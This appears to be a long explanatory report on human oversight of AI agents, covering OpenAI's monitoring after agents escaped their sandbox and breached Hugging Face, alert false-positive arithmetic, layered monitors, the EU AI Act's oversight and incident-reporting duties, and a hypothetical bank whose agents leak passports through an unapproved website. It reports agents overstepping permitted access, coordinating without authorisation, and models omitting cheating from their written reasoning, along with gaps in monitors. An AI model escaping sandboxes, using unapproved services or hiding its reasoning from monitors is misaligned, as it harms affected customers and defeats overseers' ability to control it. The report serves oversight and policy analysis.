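By 18 November, monitoring covered most internal and external uses of OpenAI's most advanced models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Alerts about external use, however, do not routinely go to OpenAI's staff. Where the system supports it, the monitor can pause a customer's conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A business with nobody to receive those alerts gets much less protection from them.

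### Would an earlier page have prevented the breach?

OpenAI said in August that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In October, it reported the results of running the new monitors on the agents' recorded behaviour. The monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

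Before the replay, OpenAI had used what its investigators learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. The result is therefore good evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of July, but weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

Agents first regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, more than 76 hours before the first confirmed breach. An alert half an hour later would have given staff about three days' warning. OpenAI gave a figure of 30 hours, so it seems to have counted the escape from a later event, perhaps from 9 July, when an agent took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. If so, the new monitors might not have paged anyone during almost two days of forbidden internet access.

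An incident in September is better evidence, because nobody knew the outcome in advance. During a training run, a model got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training on its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. But this is one success, and OpenAI has not published the monitors' detection rates.

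Even a perfect monitor only gets a warning to somebody. The June alert had already reached staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. Two things have to go right:

**chance of preventing harm = chance that a warning arrives in time × chance that people then stop the activity**

Suppose each chance is 50%, so the company prevents a quarter of incidents. If it raises only the chance of detection to 90%, it prevents 45%. Giving staff a firm rule that raises only the second chance to 90% has the same effect. Doing both prevents 81%. OpenAI's replay tested only detection.

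The alert on 19 July came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its offices. Even without better detection, if staff had applied the 30-minute rule, they would have paused the tests more than two hours before the agents read the company's stored secrets. However, the alert came from a general security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning, so the rule would have to cover security alerts as well.

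The rule's likely effect in June is harder to judge. The responders might have called the alert a false positive because it came from a hacking test, even though agents were moving around the network. OpenAI could close this loophole by not letting staff dismiss an alert when the agents did what it describes, even if their behaviour seems harmless. Its planned escalation rules should help, since they list unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger.

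Clear authority over restarts also matters, because the breach came from tests that began after the July repair. A default stop only gains time, which somebody has to use to find out what happened. That person must also be allowed to refuse when colleagues want to resume.

The first people known to have noticed the message board, in May, were employees who were not responding to an alarm. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, gives employees a process for reporting what they notice. Safety and alignment teams investigate the reports and decide which to make public, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). One of the first six published cases involved agents sharing files without authorisation. OpenAI warned that the cases do not show how often its models misbehave, so outsiders cannot tell from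 them how many problems employees notice or miss.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Each day, the monitor produces 9 real alerts and about 500 false alarms.

**alert precision = real alerts ÷ all alerts = 9 ÷ 509 = 1.8%**

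At ten minutes each, the alerts take about 85 staff hours a day, which is full-time work for nearly 11 people. They spend more than 83 of those hours on false alarms.

Because there are almost 10,000 harmless runs for every harmful one, even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces far more false alerts than real ones. Better detection would barely improve the precision, since only 2% of alerts would be real even if the monitor caught all 10 harmful runs. If the company instead cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, staff would receive about 59 alerts a day, and 15% of them would be real.

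A 30-minute pause rule makes false alarms more disruptive, because any that staff do not clear in time will stop harmless work. The 509 alerts arrive at an average of 21 an hour, and one person can clear six an hour. The company would need four people on duty day and night to keep up, and more when several alerts came at once.

### What a second filter gains and misses

OpenAI tries to reduce the load on people by checking activity in up to four layers. Small programs called activation probes look for suspicious patterns inside the model as it runs, and OpenAI deliberately sets them to flag too much. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the activity still looks suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the agent's record with network logs and other evidence to determine whether to alert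 a person. OpenAI skips the probes for some of this work, including its employees' use of Codex.

Suppose the company in the example adds one more filter, which passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| Each day | One filter | Two filters |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reach staff | 509 | 33 |
| Real alerts among them | 9 | 8.1 |
| Alert precision | 1.8% | 24% |
| Staff hours | 85 | 5.5 |
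| Harmful runs that staff never see | 1 | 1.9 |

The second filter saves almost 80 hours a day but nearly doubles the number of harmful runs that never reach a person. It could still be worth having. If tired reviewers recognise only half of the real alerts in the long list, they catch 4.5 a day, compared with 7.3 if they recognise 90% of those in the short list. At that 90% rate, the filter would reduce the number caught only if reviewers already recognised more than 81% of the real alerts in the long list.

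This calculation assumes that a real alert is as likely to get through the second filter as any other. In practice, both filters may miss the same thing, such as a slow theft of data that looks like an ordinary backup. The example also treats all harmful runs as equally serious, but the one the filter discards could be the worst.

OpenAI partly guards against this by sending the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. In the example, one harmful run a day gets past the first filter, so a 5% sample would include one about every 20 days. This would prevent little harm, but it would help the company estimate how much the filter was missing, provided the next layer recognised the harmful runs it received.

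### False alarms at night and at weekends

Even with these layers, OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging staff at all hours about everything it monitors. Except for the training of its most advanced models, it pages staff only during working hours, if at all. This is understandable, since people woken every night by false alarms will start to ignore them, but it means there are no round-the-clock alerts in an area where OpenAI has already had trouble.

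The Hugging Face breach came from a test, not a training run, so a similar alert would apparently now wait until working hours. The security alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends by UTC date. The agents first breached Hugging Face at 9:38 on a Friday evening in San Francisco. By nine on Monday morning, when someone working office hours would first have read an alert about it, the agents had already downloaded the company's private code.

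In the replay, the page would have gone out by Thursday afternoon, so paging staff only during working hours might have been enough that time. For alerts at night, an automatic pause would be useful even if it sometimes stopped harmless work. That would waste some computer time, but staff could sleep and sort out the false alarms in the morning.

### What monitoring costs

Security teams have long worked with this kind of overload. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They also cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres. That figure does not show whether alerts caused the burnout, or how many attacks the exhausted staff missed. But people also caught Anthropic's planted command less often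 as they saw more prompts, and together these findings are a good reason not to assume that reviewers will check the 500th alert as carefully as the first.

Clearing an alert about an AI agent may also take more expertise than clearing one about a suspicious login. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new customers. If a monitor flags a rejected application, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which might take more than ten minutes.

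Before anyone can review an alert, the company has to record what its agents do. A bank could log every reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents, but storing and processing it all would become impractical. The records are also spread across companies that do not share them. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging less detail overall and monitoring most heavily where a mistake would do the most harm. An agent that checks loan applications would get more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings.

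This is sensible as long as the company knows what its agents can reach. At Amazon, an engineer had broader permissions than expected, so a risk rating based on the expected permissions would have been too low.

Running the monitors also costs money. OpenAI's new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic reduced the extra cost of one of its systems from 23% to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. But that system looks for policy violations in a model's output, which may be easier than reconstructing what an agent has done over several hours. The approach also depends on the cheap check catching problems, because most of what it lets through gets no further analysis.

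Stopping is also expensive. OpenAI paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. A company that has just been through such a pause may be reluctant to order another, which is a reason to agree on the rule before the next alert.

### When the written reasoning reveals less

Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on models writing down their reasoning. During the July attack, agents often stated their intentions plainly, which made the replay easier for the monitors than it would have been if the agents had written little. OpenAI's own evaluations found that the chain of thought of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

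Punishing a model for what its reasoning reveals does not reliably make it more open. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to cheat while leaving the evidence out of their reasoning. When a monitor flags something during training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged so that the model has no incentive to hide. The monitor also runs alongside training without delaying it, so an agent can continue during an investigation.

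Monitors can still examine actions, such as a connection to a forbidden address. But written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, whereas an action may leave little or no time to respond. A model that writes down less of its reasoning could therefore leave people less time to intervene, even if the monitors eventually catch everything.

Suppose the monitor in the example becomes worse at reading a new model and detects 60% of harmful runs instead of 90%. The number of real alerts falls from 9 to 6, but the total falls only from 509 to 506, so staff might not notice the decline. To discover it, the company would need to test the monitor with harmful runs it already knew about.

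### AI as the first responder

OpenAI already uses AI to decide whether an alarm is worth a person's attention. Boris Tane wants AI agents to deal with the incident too, and has founded a company based on that idea. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) describes the proposal and explains what could go wrong with it.

Tane argues that agents can now do most of the work of on-call engineers, who respond when a company's software fails. An agent would investigate each alert and fix what it could. It would page an engineer only for a genuinely new problem, and would hand over the evidence it had collected. Tane expects that most teams won't do this, but thinks they should.

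The proposal addresses a real problem. If 98% of alerts are false, a person who answers them all will nearly always be woken for no reason. An agent can also start work immediately. It could have saved the engineer in the night-time data transfer described earlier most of the 14 minutes spent working out what the alarm meant.

Companies are beginning to sell such agents. PagerDuty, which makes software for alerting on-call staff, has introduced one called Paige. A PagerDuty executive told ITPro, in *‘This is a massive change’*, that the company's customers are dealing with more incidents, partly because they are using AI to write more code, some of it fragile. If that is right, companies may turn to AI responders because people can no longer keep up.

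ResolveAI sells a product that handles alerts first and passes on those it cannot resolve. Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model* gives the company's results on 49 incidents, each of which the model investigated five times. The model passed 38.8% of these investigations, up from 6.9% before training. The company chose difficult incidents, so the model should do better on routine ones. But Tane's proposal depends on an agent recognising when it cannot solve a problem, and a pass rate does not show whether the model detected its failures in the other 61% of investigations.

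Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects agents to fix many incidents. The danger is an incident that an agent tries to fix but cannot. Its attempts make things worse, and a person gets involved only after several have failed. That person then has to understand both the original fault, which was too complex for the agent, and everything the agent has changed. The agent may keep making changes while the person tries to undo them.

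More capable models might not remove this danger. Hochstein argues that their behaviour will become more complex but no more like a person's, so colleagues will find it harder to predict. This is Bainbridge's argument about takeovers, with the added difficulty that the automation is still acting when the person arrives.

Hochstein is predicting such an incident, not reporting one. People also make faults worse, as Knight's staff did when they removed the working code from seven servers. To settle the dispute, a company would need to compare how often agents and engineers make similar incidents worse, and how long recovery takes afterwards. Until somebody publishes such figures, it makes sense to set stricter rules for agents that make repairs than for agents that only collect evidence, which can do little damage. An agent that makes repairs should have to page a person after its first failed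 attempt, and that person should be able to stop all its repairs with one command.

The company also has to decide how long the agent may work alone before it calls an engineer. If the agent uses 20 minutes of a 30-minute time budget, the engineer has 10 minutes left for the hardest kind of incident.

### Testing whether people would notice

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. It is also adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. These tests can show whether the software raises an alarm, but a company also has to test its staff to find out whether they would understand the alarm and act on it.

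Airports have done this for more than two decades with Threat Image Projection. Software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Officers who flag the bag get a message that the threat was fictional, and those who miss it are notified of the miss. Supervisors can measure each officer's performance, and officers see threats often enough to keep looking for them, as with the bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe's experiments.

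A test on the X-ray screen covers only one part of a checkpoint officer's job. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. One investigator set off an alarm, but the officers who searched him failed to find the fake bomb taped to his back. A test of the X-ray screen alone would not have revealed this failure, because it happened during the search that followed the alarm.

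An organisation can find a weakness and still fail to fix it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined nine weaknesses that covert tests had revealed and officials had referred for action since 2015. By September 2018, the process for fixing them had not formally resolved any. In some cases, officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

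A company that supervises AI agents could plant a harmless anomaly, such as an agent that appears to send customer records to an unknown address but is really sending invented ones to another of the company's own computers. It would tell the person running the drill and a senior manager, but not the staff on duty. It would then record when:

- the monitor raised an alert
- the alert reached a person
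- that person opened it
- they correctly described the problem to someone else
- somebody ordered a stop
- the last affected agent stopped

These times show where the delay is. If staff open the alert in two minutes but take forty to describe the problem, the company should improve the information in the alert. If they understand it in five minutes but then wait half an hour for a manager, the company should change who is allowed to stop the work. The drills should include nights and weekends, when the people with knowledge and authority are hardest to reach.

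One drill reveals little about how often staff would catch anomalies. If they catch 18 of 20 planted ones, their true success rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. Planted anomalies may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the same person designs them all.

Staff who know about drills may dismiss a real emergency as another test. They should therefore have to respond to every alert as if it were real, and learn that an alert was a drill only after they have acted.

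Cloud companies also hold drills on live systems. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes one in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see which services depended on it. Within minutes, customers and employees lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the drill immediately, but the command to reverse the change did not work. They restored access within an hour by another method they had already tested. Google found that staff had not followed its new incident procedure, which many did not yet know well. It now tests the reversal procedure before any such large drill.

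In that drill, people noticed the problem quickly and had the authority to stop, but the stop failed. OpenAI also struggled to stop its agents completely in July. It began shutting down the ExploitGym tests on 19 July, and by 23 July its staff had reported that all work with the research model and closely related models had ended. Six days later, they found another version of the model still running.

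## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union is making the ability to stop an AI system a legal requirement for some uses. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use those systems must also appoint people capable of overseeing them. Both duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them until at least December 2027. Developers of the most powerful AI models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

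### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the law's text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so Article 14 is not meant to protect companies from their own financial losses, such as Knight Capital's.

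Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
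- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

This list covers noticing, understanding and acting. Overseers of a fast system also need to predict what it will do next and know how long they have to stop it, but the list does not include these.

The item on automation bias is weak because an overseer can explain the bias and still accept whatever the system recommends. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set a clear standard for when overseers recognise the bias, or even for when oversight is "effective".

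The requirement for a safe state matters more for agents than for software that only gives advice. If an agent stops halfway through opening a bank account, it may leave a working account whose owner nobody has identified. The provider therefore has to decide beforehand what state an agent should leave its unfinished work in when it is stopped.

Article 14 adds a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because Wolfe's experiments found no benefit from two people searching together.

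### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. On a literal reading, the same people must have all of these. That would rule out the arrangement in the night-time data transfer, where they were divided among three people.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The duty to suspend use begins only when somebody sees a reason to act, so the system keeps running by default. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no such reason in June 2026.

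Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to cover the 60 days between the first message among OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach.

The Act treats banks and other financial firms as having met the duty to monitor if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial law, but they must still appoint competent overseers.

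### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. An agent that repairs cloud software or answers questions on a staff forum, like those at Amazon and Meta, would probably fall outside these categories, even if it could do a lot of damage.

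The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people in the EU use the output.

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. These are the dates now in force, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers, including incident reporting | Applied from 2 August 2025, enforced from 2 August 2026 |
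| Oversight of high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so they have been delayed by 16 months.

### A bank's agents find another route

Suppose that in 2028 a bank uses agents from a software supplier to sign up new customers. The agents read passport scans, check credit records and decide how large an overdraft each person can have. They handle 600 applications over a ten-hour day, or one a minute. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

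The system is high-risk because its overdraft decisions involve assessing people's creditworthiness. If the agents only read passports and filled in forms, Articles 14 and 26 might not apply, even though the same passports could leak. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that few organisations have a written, approved explanation of why a system is or is not high-risk.

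At 14:00, the bank's software for reading scans breaks down. One agent finds a free website that does the same job, sends it a passport and leaves a note about it in the agents' shared workspace. The other agents start using the website too. The log records the new address, but the overseer gets no alert. The overseer checks one in every 20 finished applications, and these all look correct because the website reads passports well. By 16:00, when a colleague on the network team asks about the unfamiliar address, the agents have sent it 120 customers' passports.

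No human response could have protected the first customer, because there was no sign of trouble until that customer was harmed. An alert and a stop within ten minutes would have limited the leak to about ten people.

The bank and its supplier could still have had all their paperwork in order. This table separates the documents that would prove formal compliance from the evidence that somebody could have noticed in time:

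| Duty | Formal compliance | Evidence of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | User manual and signed training records | Overseers noticed a planted transfer to an unfamiliar address within ten minutes |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A training slide that defines it | Overseers rejected most of the wrong decisions planted in their normal queue |
| Interpret the output | A guide to the dashboard | An overseer could tell from the alert alone whose data had left and where it had gone |
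| Override decisions | A policy that lets staff reject them | Records of rejections, with the reasons |
| Stop the system | A diagram showing the stop button | A timed drill in which every agent stopped |
| Assign competent people | An organisational chart and a rota | The person on duty stopped the agents in a drill without asking a manager |
| Keep logs | A retention policy | Staff used the logs to trace a past transfer |

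IAPP found that teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

The law requires the bank to assign suitable overseers and the supplier to design a system that people can oversee effectively. Splitting these duties between two companies makes it easy to confuse assigned oversight with effective oversight. After the leak, the supplier could argue that the new address was visible in the log, and the bank could argue that it had trained its overseer but the supplier's software had raised no alarm. A regulator who looked only at the documents might accept both arguments.

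A missed transfer would not by itself prove that either company had broken the law. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but even a well-equipped person will sometimes miss one. Results from repeated drills would help a regulator tell whether one person had lapsed or almost nobody could have supervised the system.

### Can people keep up with agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Lawmakers drafted the Act before agents were widely used. It assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that each company's role is clear.

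They give the example of an office vending machine that Anthropic asked its Claude model to run. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to staff who asked for them. By the end of the month it had lost money. No single mistake explained the result, so an overseer who judged one sale at a time might have approved most sales. Article 14 refers mostly to a system's "output", a word that fits a recommendation better than a month of connected actions.

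Srikumar and Nguyen make the more practical criticism that the Act relies on monitoring that is not yet mature enough for the number of agents companies are using. They report that the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Overseers therefore have more actions to follow, and more of those actions can do harm before anyone reviews them.

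One reply is that Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, rather than requiring people to keep up with whatever a company builds. If nobody can follow the bank's agents at full speed, the supplier has to slow them down, restrict what they can do or make them pause when something unusual happens. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion in 1983 about processes that fail too fast for people to respond.

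This is the better reading of the text, but it will change little unless regulators enforce it strictly. The duty to enable overseers applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and providers must build in safeguards only when technically feasible. A supplier could try to use either condition to defend a system that is too fast for its overseers.

Better design does not always make an agent reliable. Anthropic repeated the vending machine trial with newer models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

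### Building the limits into the system

The bank could have prevented the passport leak by having its network block every address not on an approved list. The agents' first attempt to reach the website would have failed even if nobody had noticed anything wrong, and applications would have waited until somebody repaired the document reader.

Srikumar and Nguyen object to the view that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them, because restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted. For example, an approved list would not stop an agent from emailing a passport to the wrong person through the bank's own mail server. The bank needs the list for routes it can foresee and monitoring for the others.

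Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose building legal as well as technical limits into the system. A registry would link every agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, which software would check whenever the agent tried to act. The terms could reflect the laws and court decisions in force at that moment, and the responsible person or company could revoke the agent's authority.

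In the bank's case, the software would block the transfer because nobody had authorised the agents to share identity documents with the website. A registry could also help outsiders, such as the moderator of the German wiki, find out whom to contact about an agent.

Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical controls can establish that an agent had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. The controls are improving, though. Their paper describes a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026, which isolates each agent and can quarantine one that tries to escape, using separate hardware.

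A program can easily check whether an address is on an approved list, but it may struggle to apply a legal term, such as deciding whether sharing data is "proportionate". If an AI model makes that judgement, somebody has to oversee the model too. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the design in practice and that some participants would remain outside it.

### A supervisor that starts from the firm

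The AI Act's duty of human oversight covers only high-risk systems and does not apply until December 2027. In the United States, FINRA already applies its existing rules to any broker that uses AI agents, whatever their level of risk.

Article 14 is more precise than FINRA's 2026 report about what the overseer must be able to do, especially about stopping the system. The report discusses regular checks of logged outputs, which could reveal the bank's leak but might come days too late. A good rule would combine FINRA's broad coverage with Article 14's detail. European banks are already partly covered by such a combination, since EU financial rules apply to them whether or not an AI system is high-risk.

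### Reporting serious incidents

Outsiders find it hard to judge oversight inside a company, but incident reports can give them some evidence. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, to track serious incidents and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body.

The Act gives no number of days for these reports. The deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily and use to show that they comply:

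| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

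All these periods start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the incident happens. OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026, so a five-day period would have ended on 25 July, two weeks after the breach. OpenAI told the Commission before announcing its involvement on 21 July, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

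A developer that does not notice an incident never faces a deadline. The Code partly addresses this by expecting developers to look for incidents in news reports, social media posts and research papers.

The reports could be a useful check on awareness because they must include the incident's start date and the chain of events that led to it. The final report must also analyse the root cause and describe any related patterns, such as near misses. But the nine required items do not include when staff first noticed a sign or what they did about it. If regulators also asked for this information, they could calculate how long each of the five steps took.

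The bank's case would come under a different duty, in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the general reporting deadline as 15 days, with shorter deadlines for deaths and the most widespread harm. Financial firms already report major computer incidents under another EU law. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*, the draft guidance would require them to file an extra report under the AI Act only for violations of fundamental rights, including privacy. A leak of 120 passports would probably count as such a violation.

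In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. At the bank, one agent found the website and the others copied it. A report on the first agent alone would leave out how the leak spread.

#### What companies have reported so far

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but had filed no formal report on another incident by mid-September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

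The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, so OpenAI may have been entitled not to report the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

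News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. Euractiv says it did not. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who confirmed, while discussing the wiki, that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He would not say when it had arrived, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

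The AI Office can seek information that companies do not volunteer. On 29 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information, some of which asked how developers monitor their models on the market. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Lawsuits may also uncover more information. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

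Employees can contact the AI Office through an anonymous inbox, which could help if a manager has dismissed a warning. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes another channel for companies that build products on a developer's model. The general complaints tool does not cover Article 55, so a member of the public who finds agents misbehaving on their own website has no obvious formal way to report them. The Code expects developers to tell outsiders about direct reporting channels, but only if these exist.
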